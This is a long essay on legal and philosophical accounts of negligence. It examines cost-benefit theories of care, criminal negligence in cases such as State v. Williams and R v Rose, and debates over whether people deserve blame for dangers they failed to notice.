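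Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, points out that a whole industry may neglect a worthwhile precaution because no one firm gains enough from evaluating it. Hemel sees this as a reason for courts to look beyond industry custom.

Habit also reduces the thinking that care requires. *Mindlessness and Nondurable Precautions* (Heald 1993) draws on psychological research suggesting that most remembering is an automatic response to familiar situations. A driver who always checks the mirror before changing lanes barely has to think about it. But a habit needs a familiar trigger, and a checklist covers only what its author thought of, so neither is much help with an unusual combination of facts.

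Grady distinguishes the care the law requires from how consistently anyone can provide it. Suppose the Hand formula requires an inspector to check an aircraft's cargo door once before each takeoff. Over a career, even a reasonable inspector will probably forget once or twice, and never forgetting might take more effort than it is worth. Grady quotes an old estimate that drivers make 20 decisions a mile and one error every two miles, but have a collision only once every 61,000 miles, which works out to one error in 40 decisions and one collision for about every 30,500 errors.

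Grady argued in 1994 that American courts usually treat each lapse as negligence. In 1931, for example, a federal appeals court held that a roller coaster employee's single failure to apply a brake was negligent in itself. Because people can be liable in such cases even if they were as consistent as it was sensible to be, Grady called this a pocket of strict liability, meaning liability without fault. But a Colorado jury excused a lawyer who forgot to file a claim on time, and an appeals court let the verdict stand in 1985. Heald found that the common law allows juries to treat some forgetting as reasonable. The economists Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat have likewise argued that reasonable people sometimes lapse, and that holding them liable for it distorts their incentives.

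Grady's emphasis had changed by *The American Negligence Rule* (2019), which found that American juries routinely forgive drivers who don't check their blind spots and surgeons who leave sponges in patients, and that trial judges increasingly let these verdicts stand. It would be odd to forgive a driver for skipping a one-second mirror check that every driver knows to make, but condemn someone for missing an inference that needed twenty minutes of uninterrupted thought.

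Judges and jurors also can't see how much anyone thought. Shavell describes a doctor who listens carefully to a patient's heart but worries that a court won't believe it, and so orders an unnecessary electrocardiogram that leaves a record. In one of his numerical examples, courts often misjudge how much care people took, so a person can lower their expected total cost of care and damages from 6.3 to 5.45 by taking more than the ideal amount of care. If real courts make similar mistakes, the threat of liability for missed inferences may partly produce tests and paperwork instead of better thinking.

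### Is care owed to others a matter of cost?

Many legal theorists reject the economic account. Zipursky treats negligence law as relational, meaning that a careless person wrongs someone to whom they owed care and does not simply fail to minimise society's costs. On this kind of view, the nurse who should have noticed a tenfold overdose owed the child that check, and she couldn't justify skipping it by showing that her time was worth slightly more elsewhere.

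English judges have also sometimes been reluctant to consider the burden of precautions. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit out of a ground injured a woman standing in the road. The House of Lords found for the club because the risk was so small. But Lord Reid said that the difficulty of taking precautions should not count, and that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. He later accepted that expense can be a valid reason for ignoring a small risk.

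Economists have a good reply to the charge that they care only about money. According to Shavell, social welfare can include anything people care about, such as fairness, which he leaves out of most of his analysis only for convenience. Besides, any theory has to let people stop thinking at some point. A doctor who never stopped thinking about one patient would neglect the others, who are also owed care.

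This reply is stronger when thinking takes time from other patients than when it takes time from the doctor's leisure. But one can give the victim's loss more weight than the actor's convenience and keep the rest of the model. The builder has to think seven minutes longer if we double the weight on L − B, and 23 minutes longer if we multiply it by ten. So even a large disagreement about how to weigh other people's safety against one's own time only moderately changes how long a careful person should think.

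The disagreement matters more for the risk that remains after 46 minutes, which averages about $20 per job. Under negligence law, the people in the house bear this risk because the builder was careful. Gabriel Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticises the Hand formula and, as its title suggests, concerns this sort of risk. Under strict liability, the builder would pay for the accident however long she had thought. Shavell shows that she would still have a reason to take the right amount of care, since she would bear all the costs, and that she would have a better reason than under negligence to turn down jobs that are not worth their risk. The court would not have to decide how long she should have thought, but it also would not decide whether she had wronged anyone, which a relational theorist thinks is the purpose of a negligence case.

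## When failing to see a danger is a crime

A builder who stops thinking too soon and brings down a ceiling may have to pay for the damage. Sending her to prison needs a stronger justification, because punishment expresses blame and she never saw the danger. In American and English law, a serious crime usually requires awareness of the risk, and homicide is the main exception.

### Recklessness and negligence in the Model Penal Code

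The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. The code ranks four states of mind from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Antill (2022) describes this scheme as dominant in American criminal law.

Under section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A person is negligent if they should be aware of such a risk but are not. In both cases, the conduct must be a "gross deviation" from what the law expects of someone in that situation. A landlord who suspects that his heater leaks and rents out the flat anyway may be reckless. If he has the same information but never considers that the heater might leak, he is at most negligent. If a statute names no state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness.

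The words "should be aware" make the Code's definition of negligence narrower than the one used in claims for damages. A driver who knows he is going too fast can be negligent in the civil sense, but the Code's definition is about failing to notice a danger. The Code also judges that failure in light of the circumstances the person knew, so its "should be aware" is closer to the Restatement's "reason to know" than to the Restatement's "should know", which can require someone to investigate.

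"Gross deviation" excludes ordinary mistakes. If care required the builder to think for 46 minutes and she stopped after 35, she might owe damages, but hardly anyone would call that a gross deviation. Knocking down the wall without any thought might be one, but the Code doesn't give a threshold. In Hawaii, which uses much the same definition, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* leaves the jury to decide in the end whether the defendant's behaviour "should be condemned", which gives jurors little guidance beyond their own sense of who deserves to be convicted.

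The Code's drafters defended punishing negligence by arguing that the threat of punishment gives people another reason to use their faculties before they act. In their official commentary, they allowed for a defendant's blindness or sudden heart attack, but not for his intelligence or temperament. A slow-witted defendant is therefore in nearly the same position as Menlove was with his hayrick, except that his failure must be gross.

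### Wilful blindness

The leading modern definition of wilful blindness comes from a patent case about deep fryers, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought an SEB fryer locally, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied nearly everything but its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him what it had copied. Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales it encouraged would infringe a patent.

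The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge if the defendant believes it highly probable that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The appeals court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the decision was the first in which the Supreme Court applied this criminal law doctrine to a civil patent case.

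Wilful blindness differs from carelessness because the person has already done most of the reasoning. A landlord who thinks his heater is probably leaking, and tells the engineer not to test it, has drawn the conclusion and is avoiding the proof. The doctor who never thought of a blood clot had no such belief to avoid confirming, so he was not wilfully blind to the clot, however obvious it was.

### *State v. Williams*

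*State v. Williams* (1971), decided by the Court of Appeals of Washington, concerned a 17-month-old boy who died after a tooth became infected. The infection spread through his mouth and cheeks and became gangrenous. He could not eat, and malnutrition made him vulnerable to the pneumonia that killed him on 12 September 1968. His mother, aged 20, and stepfather, a 24-year-old labourer who had left school after the sixth grade, had not taken him to a doctor. The trial judge found them guilty of manslaughter, although he found that they loved the child and did not realise how ill he was.

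The pathologist thought the infection had lasted about two weeks, and that treatment in the last week would have been too late. The case therefore depended on what the parents should have understood between 1 and 5 September. During those days the boy was fussy and could not keep food down. His cheek swelled, went down and swelled again, and turned a bluish colour. The pathologist said the smell of gangrene would have been present for about ten days before the death, which includes most of that period, but the court's summary of what the parents noticed does not mention a smell. The parents thought he had a toothache, gave him aspirin and waited for the swelling to go down.

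Manslaughter by negligence required gross negligence at common law, but Washington's statutes required only a failure to use "ordinary caution". A defendant who fell below the standard of a reasonably prudent person was therefore guilty "regardless of his ignorance, good intentions and good faith". The appeals court accepted that parents need not call a doctor at the first sign of illness, but they must call one when an ordinarily prudent parent would think it necessary. It held that the symptoms had reached that point while there was still time to save the child.

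The parents were guilty if an ordinary parent would have concluded that the boy needed a doctor, and a blue, swollen cheek on a baby who can't keep food down probably does support that conclusion. The trial judge's remark that "no layman regards a toothache as dangerous to life" seems to undermine the conviction, but the parents did not have to infer that the boy might die.

They had another reason for staying away from the doctor. Both testified that they were afraid a doctor would report them and the welfare department would take the boy, as they had heard it had taken a cousin's child. The stepfather was Native American and the mother partly so. In 1978 Congress found that agencies had been breaking up an alarmingly high percentage of Native American families, often without good reason, so the fear was not foolish. Staying away for this reason wasn't wilful blindness, because they were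 trying to keep the boy, not to avoid learning what was wrong with him. But the risk of losing him was a reason not to seek help, and the court never asked how heavily a reasonable parent in their position would have weighed it. That risk could easily have outweighed what they took to be a toothache, though it should not have outweighed a serious illness.

Washington's legislature replaced these statutes in 1975, and manslaughter there now requires at least criminal negligence, which involves a gross deviation from reasonable care. It is doubtful that the evidence in *Williams* would meet that test.

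### *R v Rose*

The English case involved a professional with far more training than these parents, who failed to do something her job required. On 15 February 2012 Honey Rose, an optometrist, tested the eyes of Vincent Barker, aged seven, at a Boots shop in Ipswich. An assistant had already photographed the backs of his eyes. *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017), decided by the Court of Appeal, records that the images showed swelling of the optic nerve, and that any competent optometrist who saw it would have sent him to hospital urgently. Rose noted that this was a routine check and that he had had a few headaches over Christmas, which had gone. She asked to see him again in a year. Vincent died in July from a build-up of fluid on the brain, which surgeons could have treated at any time until his final collapse.

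Optometrists have a statutory duty to examine the inside of the eye, and Rose had not done so properly. According to the At Work Partnership, she seems to have looked at the wrong images by mistake. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and the trial judge gave her a two-year suspended sentence.

In England, this crime requires a negligent breach of duty that caused the death. A reasonable person must also have been able to foresee that the breach gave rise to a serious and obvious risk of death, and the breach must have been so exceptionally bad as to deserve punishment. The trial judge had told the jurors to consider whether the risk would have been obvious to a competent optometrist who knew what Rose would have known had she done her job. The Court of Appeal held that this instruction was wrong and quashed the conviction.

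The appeal judges reasoned that foreseeability is judged looking forward from the moment of the breach. *Rose v Regina*, a summary of the case, quotes the test as "not what would, could or should have been known but for the breach". The imagined optometrist therefore has only the information Rose had. She sees an apparently healthy boy at a routine appointment, and knows that skipping part of the examination might mean missing something fatal. The Law Gazette reports that the judges held that this possibility was not an obvious risk of death. They added that the answer might have been different if the boy's symptoms had suggested danger.

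Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one child in 100,000 who comes for a routine test has this kind of swelling, and that half of those children die without treatment. Before anyone looks at the images, the risk of death from not looking is 1 in 200,000. Once someone has seen the swelling, the risk from doing nothing is 1 in 2. If we value a life at £2 million, the risk before looking justifies £10 of precaution, which easily covers the minute or so it takes to look at existing photographs. So failing to look is careless on the Hand formula, but the risk of death is far from obvious.

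The judges also worried about other professions. Rose's barrister, Stern (2017), quotes their warning that the opposite rule would make people guilty of manslaughter for omitting routine eye or blood tests that would have revealed a fatal condition. They still called what Rose had done a serious breach of duty and left it to her regulator, which later suspended her, according to the law firm CMS's report *Optometrist cleared of gross negligence manslaughter by the Court of Appeal*.

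*Williams* and *Rose* might well have been decided differently if each court had applied the other's rule. Washington in 1968 required only ordinary negligence that caused the death, and Rose's examination was clearly negligent. To convict the Williamses, an English jury would have had to find that a reasonable parent would have seen an obvious risk of death in the first five days of September. The Court of Appeal has held that a recognisable risk of something serious is not enough.

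### Does *Rose* reward not looking?

Suppose that another optometrist opens the right images, sees the swelling, and carelessly decides that it can wait. She has done more of her job than Rose did, but she faces a greater risk of prison. Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, and other English criminal lawyers have discussed the problem that people seem to have a reason to stay ignorant if ignorance is an excuse even when their own breach caused it.

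The Court of Appeal returned to this worry two years later in *Mohammed Abdul Kuddus v The Queen* (2019). Megan Lee, aged 15, ordered a takeaway online, and her friend typed "Nuts, prawns" in the comments box. The manager saw the note but did not take it very seriously. The meal contained peanut protein, and she died. Mohammed Kuddus, who owned the business and cooked part of her order, had no proper system for dealing with allergies, but there was no evidence that anyone had shown him the note. The trial judge had treated telling the restaurant as telling him. The Court of Appeal quashed his manslaughter conviction because, without the note, he could foresee only that a customer with a dangerous allergy might turn up one day. (This is the same reluctance to pool knowledge that the D.C. Circuit showed in the case about SAIC.)

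The judges denied that owners could escape all responsibility by keeping themselves "unsighted". Kuddus could still be liable in negligence, and he had pleaded guilty to health and food safety offences and been sentenced to prison terms of five months and three months. The judges also left open the possibility of convicting someone, in an appropriate case, for failing to set up a protective system.

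This answers most of the worry about incentives. An optometrist who skips an examination doesn't know that her patient is the one child in 100,000, and she risks her career for little gain. If she skips it because she suspects something, she already has some of the information that would make the danger foreseeable.

The complaint about fairness is harder to answer. Greenberg (2021), in *Why Criminal Responsibility for Negligence Cannot Be Indirect*, argues that courts should judge what counts as a risk by the defendant's own evidence. This supports the result in *Rose*, since the optometrist who saw the swelling had evidence that a child might die and Rose did not. Greenberg uses the point against theories that trace blame for ignorance to an earlier fault, because on those theories it is hard to see why evidence the defendant culpably failed to get should not count against the defendant.

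That seems right for a blood test nobody has taken, but it is harder to accept in *Rose*, where the photographs were on the shop's computer before the examination began and Rose had a duty to look at them. Her failure fell somewhere between not inquiring and not drawing a conclusion, but the court treated it as clearly a failure to inquire.

### Hart's two questions

None of these cases settles whether it is just to punish a person for failing to see a danger. H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known defence of such punishment in a 1961 essay, *Negligence, Mens Rea, and Criminal Responsibility*. He was replying to lawyers who thought that a negligent person's mind is blank, so punishing them is no better than punishing someone for an accident.

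Hart would punish negligence only if the accused failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and could have taken them given their own mental and physical capacities. This keeps the standard of care the same for everyone but excuses people who could not have met it.

One of his examples is a railway signalman who goes off to play cards and forgets that a train is due. If his memory and intelligence are normal, Hart saw no reason to accept that he could not help it merely because the train did not come into his mind. We say that people could have remembered or could have checked, and we have evidence for it, such as how they manage on other days. (Philosophers now call a developed form of this idea the capacitarian view.)

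The court in *Williams* didn't ask Hart's second question and said that ignorance made no difference. The answer isn't obvious. The stepfather had taken the same child to a doctor in April, so he could recognise some illnesses that needed treatment, but recognising a dangerous infection behind a toothache takes more knowledge. Rose could certainly have examined the boy's eyes, because it was her job. If her lapse was gross, Hart's questions would seem to allow her conviction, since they concern the precaution she omitted and don't separately require an obvious risk of death.

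### Can anyone control a risk they don't perceive?

In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue that nobody deserves punishment for negligence. On their view, a person is culpable for choosing, without a good enough reason, to impose a risk they are aware of. In *Inferring Culpability from Negligence*, Manwaring (2025) calls people who hold this view choice theorists.

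Their main argument is about control. While the signalman is playing cards, the train is not in his mind, so nothing he is thinking about gives him a reason to get up. He could have gone back if he had remembered, but remembering isn't something he decided against. If he had knowingly taken a chance earlier, for example by sitting down to play when he knew that he tends to forget, they could hold him responsible for that choice. (Some philosophers extend this demand for an earlier choice into a regress argument that leaves very few people to blame.)

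Alexander and Ferzan also object to the reasonable person standard because they think there is no principled way to say how much the reasonable person knows. It has to be more than the defendant knew, since someone with exactly the defendant's beliefs would see what the defendant saw. It also has to be less than everything, since someone who knew everything would know whether a train will crash, rather than seeing a risk that it might.

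Hart's followers can reply that control doesn't require attention at every moment. A driver can control the car while thinking about dinner because she would notice if it drifted, and the signalman has a similar ability to notice the time. Alexander and Ferzan can grant that he has this ability and still ask why he deserves punishment for an occasion when it failed, since he didn't choose that failure. Hart's answer is that the law owes people a fair opportunity to obey, and that the signalman had one. This answer seems sufficient for a simple duty that someone has accepted, such as watching for a train. It is weaker for an inference that takes several steps, because even able people who are trying hard often miss such inferences.

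The argument about the reasonable person is overstated. No formula fixes how much that person knows, but courts can narrow the range by assuming the same information the defendant had, as in *Rose*, and asking only what an ordinarily able person would have inferred from it.

Choice theorists would not have to acquit everyone who fails to think about the details of a danger. Ferzan describes a kind of recklessness in which a person knows that what they are doing is dangerous without thinking about exactly why. A driver racing through a town may never think of pedestrians, but he knows that racing is dangerous. The signalman doesn't realize that what he is doing is dangerous, and neither did the parents in *Williams*.

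### What a missed danger shows about a person

Andrew Simester, in *Fundamentals of Criminal Law* (2021), offers a different defence. As Manwaring explains it, people are culpable when they respond badly to reasons in a way that reflects a moral vice, and negligence is evidence of this. If an anaesthetist doesn't realise why the alarms are sounding during surgery, this suggests he was not taking his patient's safety seriously enough, unless he is deaf and the hospital has given him no other alarm.

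Simester would normally require gross negligence because the evidence can mislead, and grossness makes us more confident that the defendant is culpable at all. Manwaring objects that even an obvious risk is not direct evidence of the defendant's thinking, so grossness only adds more evidence of the same unreliable kind.

Manwaring's objection is too strong. Imagine 1,000 people (the numbers here are invented), of whom 900 care about others' safety, 90 are indifferent and 10 are unable to notice the danger. Suppose that the caring people miss a subtle danger 30% of the time and the indifferent people 60% of the time. Then 270 caring people, 54 indifferent people and all 10 who are unable to notice will miss it, so only 16% of those who miss it are indifferent. Now suppose that the danger is obvious, and the rates fall to 1% and 20%. Then 9 caring people, 18 indifferent people and the same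 10 will miss it, so 49% of those who miss it are indifferent.

Grossness therefore helps, but people who are unable to notice the danger now make up 27% of those who miss it, up from 3%. Asking Hart's second question would exclude them and raise the indifferent share to 67%. That is still far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so on these numbers a prosecutor would need other evidence about the defendant.

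Simester thinks that failures of attention and memory reveal culpability but failures of intelligence do not, and that the standard should be adjusted for intelligence. English criminal law doesn't explicitly adjust it for any personal attribute except age, though Simester expects judges to allow for physical disabilities such as blindness. Under his adjustment, someone who stacked hay as badly as Menlove and wasn't intelligent enough to see that it might burn would still have to pay for the cottages, but he would not be guilty of manslaughter if a tenant died in the fire.

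## Whether people deserve blame for thoughts that did not occur to them

A court can make someone pay for a careless mistake without deciding whether they deserve blame for it. Most people assume that careless people usually deserve some blame, but since the 1990s several philosophers have argued that they almost never do. Like Alexander and Ferzan, who oppose punishing negligence, these philosophers think it matters a great deal that the relevant thought never occurred to the careless person. Their argument, if sound, also rules out a good deal of moral blame for things other than carelessness.

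### The regress argument

Ignorance is often a good excuse. In *Culpable Ignorance and Mental Disorders*, McChesney and Doucet (2019) imagine that an assassin secretly mixes arsenic into Rosa's sugar bowl, and that she then poisons a guest by sweetening his tea. Rosa is not to blame, because she didn't know about the arsenic. But if she keeps her own arsenic next to the sugar, and knew when she put it there that she might mix them up, her ignorance doesn't excuse her, because it resulted from a risk she knowingly took. Explaining blame by an earlier fault in this way is called tracing.

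Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that anyone who accepts this treatment of ignorance can blame very few people. Gideon Rosen (2004) and Neil Levy (2011) have defended versions of his argument. Simplified from the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), it runs:

1. A person who does wrong without realising it is to blame only if they are to blame for not realising it.
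2. People can't simply decide what to believe. So a person is to blame for not realising something only if this resulted from an earlier act or omission for which they are to blame.
3. If they did not realise that the earlier act or omission was wrong, the first two premises apply to it as well, and they are to blame for it only if they are to blame for something earlier still.
4. Nobody's faults go back for ever, so the blame must begin with something the person did while realising that it was wrong.

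It follows that a person is to blame for a wrong only if they realised at the time that it was wrong, or if they failed to realise it because of an earlier wrong they did knowingly.

"Realising" here means consciously believing, while acting, that all things considered one should not be doing this. Philosophers call acting against such a judgment akrasia. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman and Levy think akratic acts that leave people ignorant are very rare, while Rosen thinks we can hardly ever tell whether an act was akratic. Someone who seems to have acted against their better judgment may have talked themselves out of it a moment before. On either view, we are seldom justified in blaming anyone for a careless act. All three apply the argument to moral mistakes as well, so people whose upbringing taught them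 that some cruelty is acceptable may also have an excuse.

### Looking for an earlier fault

Holly Smith had already studied the earlier act in her essay *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). She called it a benighting act because it leaves the person ignorant when they later do wrong. In one of her examples, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He means well and thinks the treatment is right, but he has not read a recent issue of his medical journal that explained the danger. His failure to read it is the benighting act. According to Clarke, in *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, Holly Smith extends the blame to the later act only if the person actually foresaw, at the time of the benighting act, that it might lead them to do wrong unwittingly.

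Tracing gives a sensible result when there was such a moment, but it may explain less about negligence than it seems to. In *Negligence*, Amaya reports the worry that tracing only replaces blame for a careless act with blame for an earlier reckless one. If the doctor's wrong was taking a chance by ignoring his journals, he apparently committed the same wrong in every month when no premature baby came in, and treating the baby in ignorance adds nothing to blame him for.

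In many ordinary cases there is no such moment. Clarke describes leaving his office after his wife phones to ask him to buy milk. He starts thinking about a paper he is writing, drives past the shop and arrives home without the milk. He almost always remembers errands, so it was reasonable to rely on his memory, and setting an alarm would have been close to compulsive. It also wasn't wrong to think about his work while driving. If he is to blame for forgetting the milk, the blame doesn't seem to come from anything he did earlier.

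A benighting act is even harder to find when someone misses an inference. The doctor knew about his patient's operation, sore calf and breathlessness but never thought of a blood clot. Clarke could have left himself a note about the milk, but the doctor could not have left one about a conclusion he hadn't reached. He could have adopted a general precaution, such as a checklist for breathless patients, but most doctors who work without one don't believe they are doing wrong. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless have suggested that people who forget something were often aware earlier that they risked forgetting it. A doctor may likewise know that tired doctors miss things. But if he came to work rested and paid attention, there is still no earlier fault to which his mistake can be traced.

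So either this doctor is blameless or one of the premises is false. Most philosophers who have written about the argument reject a premise. Clarke thinks the conclusion is a reason to reject one, since it implies that so many everyday judgments are wrong, and "moral practice is often wiser than theory". That is some evidence against the argument, but the everyday judgments need their own defence, and philosophers have offered several.

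### Did the surgeon know?

In the regress argument, anything that doesn't come to mind counts as something the person does not know. Trofimov (2022), in *Negligence is not ignorance*, thinks this is a mistake. She describes a surgeon who gives a patient the wrong type of blood because she forgets to check the patient's record, which is accurate and easy to reach. A second surgeon does check, but someone has entered the wrong type on the record. Given what she believes, the second surgeon could avoid the mistake only by luck or by acting against her own judgment, so it would be unfair to blame her. The first surgeon could have avoided it by remembering to check the blood type first. She has known to do this since medical school and remembers it every working day, so she would not have needed luck.

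Trofimov therefore accepts that people who do wrong in ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. The forgetful surgeon is to blame for not knowing the patient's blood type because she failed to check it. But she was not ignorant of her duty to check, so there is no need to look for an earlier fault. On this account, blame requires reasonable internal access to the relevant belief, meaning that the person could have brought it to mind without undue difficulty. Trofimov contrasts such beliefs with the name of a restaurant she once visited in Venice, which she has forgotten so completely that she might not recognise it on the sign.

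Zimmerman would object that a belief plays no part in a person's reasons if it isn't in their mind, so they can't be acting in spite of it. Some philosophers reply that background beliefs influence us all the time. Someone going for a walk may choose the park partly because they believe it is pleasant, even if that thought doesn't occur to them. Trofimov agrees about such choices but doesn't think the reply helps with lapses, since the surgeon's belief that she should check doesn't explain why she didn't. Trofimov argues instead that the belief need not have played any part. In her view, it is fair to expect the surgeon to use the belief because she had it and could have used it.

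This works well for forgotten facts, but someone who misses an inference has no belief in the conclusion to recall. Clarke describes a father, Bob, who parks outside his daughter's school at a quarter to three, in a space where a car would block the school buses between three and four. He is normally back within a couple of minutes, but an administrator keeps him for half an hour. Bob believes that his car is in that space and that a car there after three will block the buses. He may even notice that he has been talking for twenty minutes, but he never infers that he is blocking the buses.

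Trofimov argues that everyone knows they ought to take reasonable care, and that a person who overlooks a foreseeable danger in an unfamiliar situation has failed to bring this general duty to mind. She applies this argument to parents who don't see how ill their baby is. They know they should consider the symptoms carefully, and if they had done so, they would have seen that the child needed a doctor.

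That seems hasty. The parents in *State v. Williams* did consider their son's symptoms, and they decided that he had a toothache. They could have recalled their duty to take care at any time that week, but doing so would not have shown them that they had misjudged the swelling. Nearly every adult can also easily recall that one should be careful. If that is enough to show that a person was not ignorant, the distinction between the two surgeons no longer separates people who deserve blame from people who don't.

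### Abilities that people fail to use

Capacitarians accept that the careless person was ignorant but deny that ignorance always excuses. On their view, people can deserve blame for failing to notice or infer something if they should have done so and had the ability and a fair opportunity. Clarke's main example, taken from H. L. A. Hart, is a workman mending a roof in a busy town who throws slates into the street without looking to see if anyone is below. Suppose it never occurred to him that he might hit someone. He could and should have turned his head, and he would then have seen the people in the street.

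Clarke proposes that a person is to blame for such an omission if they have the ordinary abilities of a responsible adult, they were free to do what they omitted, and their failure to realise that they should do it falls below a cognitive standard that applies to them. The standard depends on the person's abilities and situation. Clarke's forgetting the milk falls below his standard because he can easily remember such things even with his mind on his work, but it would not have done so if he had just driven past a horrifying crash.

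Clarke also uses the standard to answer one of Zimmerman's examples. Sam, a shopper, walks past a department store without knowing that its next customer will be its millionth and will win a prize. Nobody would blame him, and Zimmerman thinks this is because he was unaware of the opportunity. In Clarke's variation, Sam has read in that morning's paper that a dummy in the shop window will have its hand raised when the next customer will win. He sees the raised hand but walks on, because he has forgotten the article and doesn't infer that the next customer will win. His wife might have reason to complain in this version, even though he is just as unaware of the opportunity as in the first. Unlike a requirement of awareness, a standard suited to Sam's abilities and information can explain this difference.

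George Sher developed an influential capacitarian account in *Who Knew?* (2009). In his main example, Alessandra, a mother, leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute there delays her for several hours, and she forgets the dog and returns to find it unconscious. According to McChesney and Doucet, Sher holds that a person who has evidence that an act is wrong but fails to recognise it is responsible if the failure falls below an applicable standard and comes from their own settled attitudes, dispositions and traits. This view excuses someone who overlooks a danger because of a concussion, but not someone who characteristically forgets to think about risk.

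McChesney and Doucet object that Sher's account blames the wrong people. Attention deficit disorder, depression and intellectual disability also involve settled traits that can make it harder to notice facts or draw inferences from them. If a depressed friend forgets your birthday, the depression explains the lapse, but it is usually also a reason to forgive them. Sher could reply that the standard takes a person's capacities into account. But these conditions mostly make noticing harder rather than impossible, so he would have to say how much harder it must be before the standard changes, because nobody would fall below a standard that adapted to everything true of them at that moment.

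Another difficulty is that even competent people sometimes forget things. Suppose someone remembers 99 errands in every 100 (an invented rate). Forgetting the other one is a failure to use an ability they had, but it is also what an ability with a 1% failure rate produces, and nothing unusual went wrong that day. Clarke needs the first description to support blame, and it probably does support a mild complaint, such as his wife might make about the milk. It is less convincing as a ground for the severe blame people often feel when the same sort of lapse kills someone.

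### Reasonable expectations and intellectual vices

In a 2008 reply to Rosen, William FitzPatrick argued that people can be culpable for their ignorance even if they never knowingly neglected their duty to think. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is Mr Potter, a powerful businessman who treats people ruthlessly and believes that he is only being "permissibly aggressive". FitzPatrick agrees with Rosen that Potter is to blame for his ruthlessness only if he is to blame for his ignorance. But FitzPatrick holds that Potter is to blame for his ignorance if he could reasonably have been expected to think harder, given his abilities and opportunities, and didn't because of vices such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity.

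FitzPatrick's view applies well to people who have made themselves hard to inform. The former NASA official who thought statistics were worthless probably didn't believe he was neglecting a duty. If dismissiveness like his kept someone from comparing the shuttle flights, FitzPatrick could blame that person without showing that they ever acted against their own judgment.

Levy objects that it isn't reasonable to expect Potter to question his outlook when he sees no reason to. Potter can only reason from his own beliefs, and he believes his critics are not worth listening to, so if he changed his ways, it would be by accident. Clarke has a good answer. When we expect Potter to behave better, we expect him first to see the reason to, which he may well be able to do, and then to act on it. Telling him that we expect this may even help him see the reason.

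FitzPatrick's account gives less reason to blame conscientious people who have an off day. The doctor who missed the clot may be modest, hard-working and curious. If no vice explains why he missed it, then on this account he is not to blame, however obvious the conclusion was.

### Blame for caring too little

Nomy Arpaly, Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert hold that blame responds to the quality of a person's will, meaning how much regard their conduct shows for other people. A slaveholder who beats his slave shows contempt for him whether or not he has ever wondered if slavery is wrong. Talbert thinks the slaveholder is blameworthy even if his moral ignorance is not his fault. Arpaly makes a similar point about praise with the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps the runaway slave Jim escape while believing that this is wrong. She thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding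 to Jim's humanity, although he couldn't say so himself.

These philosophers reject the regress argument almost completely for moral ignorance. They are usually more forgiving of factual ignorance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A workman who throws slates off a roof with no idea that people are below does not express contempt for them. Angela Smith disagrees, because what people fail to notice can show what matters to them, as when someone forgets a close friend's birthday. Her view applies to missed inferences too. If the workman would certainly have thought of the street had his own car been parked there, his failure to think of the pedestrians shows something about how much he values them.

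Lapses are poor evidence of how much someone cares, however. Amaya describes Randy, who promises to buy groceries for his wife's party but drives straight home. Perhaps the party mattered little to him, or perhaps it mattered a great deal but he was thinking about work on a familiar road and drove home out of habit. His behaviour is the same in either case. Amaya also notes that about thirty toddlers die of heat in the United States each year after someone forgets them in a car. Typically the parent meant to stop at day care on the way to work but drove straight to the office. It would be cruel, and usually false, to conclude that such a parent did not love the child. American prosecutors and judges have responded inconsistently to these cases. Some parents never face charges, while others have received anything from a year's probation to 15 years in prison.

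FitzPatrick and Levy also object that Talbert's account separates blame from what people deserve. They think that if a person could not reasonably have been expected to do better, it is unfair to treat them harshly, whatever their conduct expressed. Talbert replies that it is not unfair to resent someone who has knowingly and deliberately hurt you. That reply has some force, but it applies to people who knew the facts and gives no reason to resent someone who didn't put them together.

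### A route of good reasoning

In *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, Alvarez and Littlejohn attack the first premise of the regress argument. They argue that people generally don't have to be at fault for being in a state to be blamed for what they do in it. For instance, people can be blamed for wrongs they commit on Earth even though they aren't to blame for being on Earth. Defenders of the premise therefore have to explain why ignorance is different, and Alvarez and Littlejohn don't think they have.

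In one example, you have written down ten things that you believe you ought to do today. A guardian angel tells you that nine of them are duties and the other is forbidden. She offers to say which, but you decline and do all ten. You seem to be to blame for the forbidden act, although you never believed that particular act was wrong. Zimmerman could answer that you knew you would do something wrong by completing the list, and that this knowledge is enough for blame. The example is a stronger objection to the view that blame requires a conscious judgment about each act than to the view that it requires some awareness of wrongdoing.

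Alvarez and Littlejohn's objection about bad reasoning bears more closely on missed inferences. A gambler on a losing streak may think that her number is now much more likely to come up at roulette. People who commit this fallacy don't notice it. Alvarez and Littlejohn argue that, on Rosen's principles, she is not to blame for her belief, and neither is almost anyone else who reasons badly, because hardly anyone knowingly adopts a belief they think they should not have.

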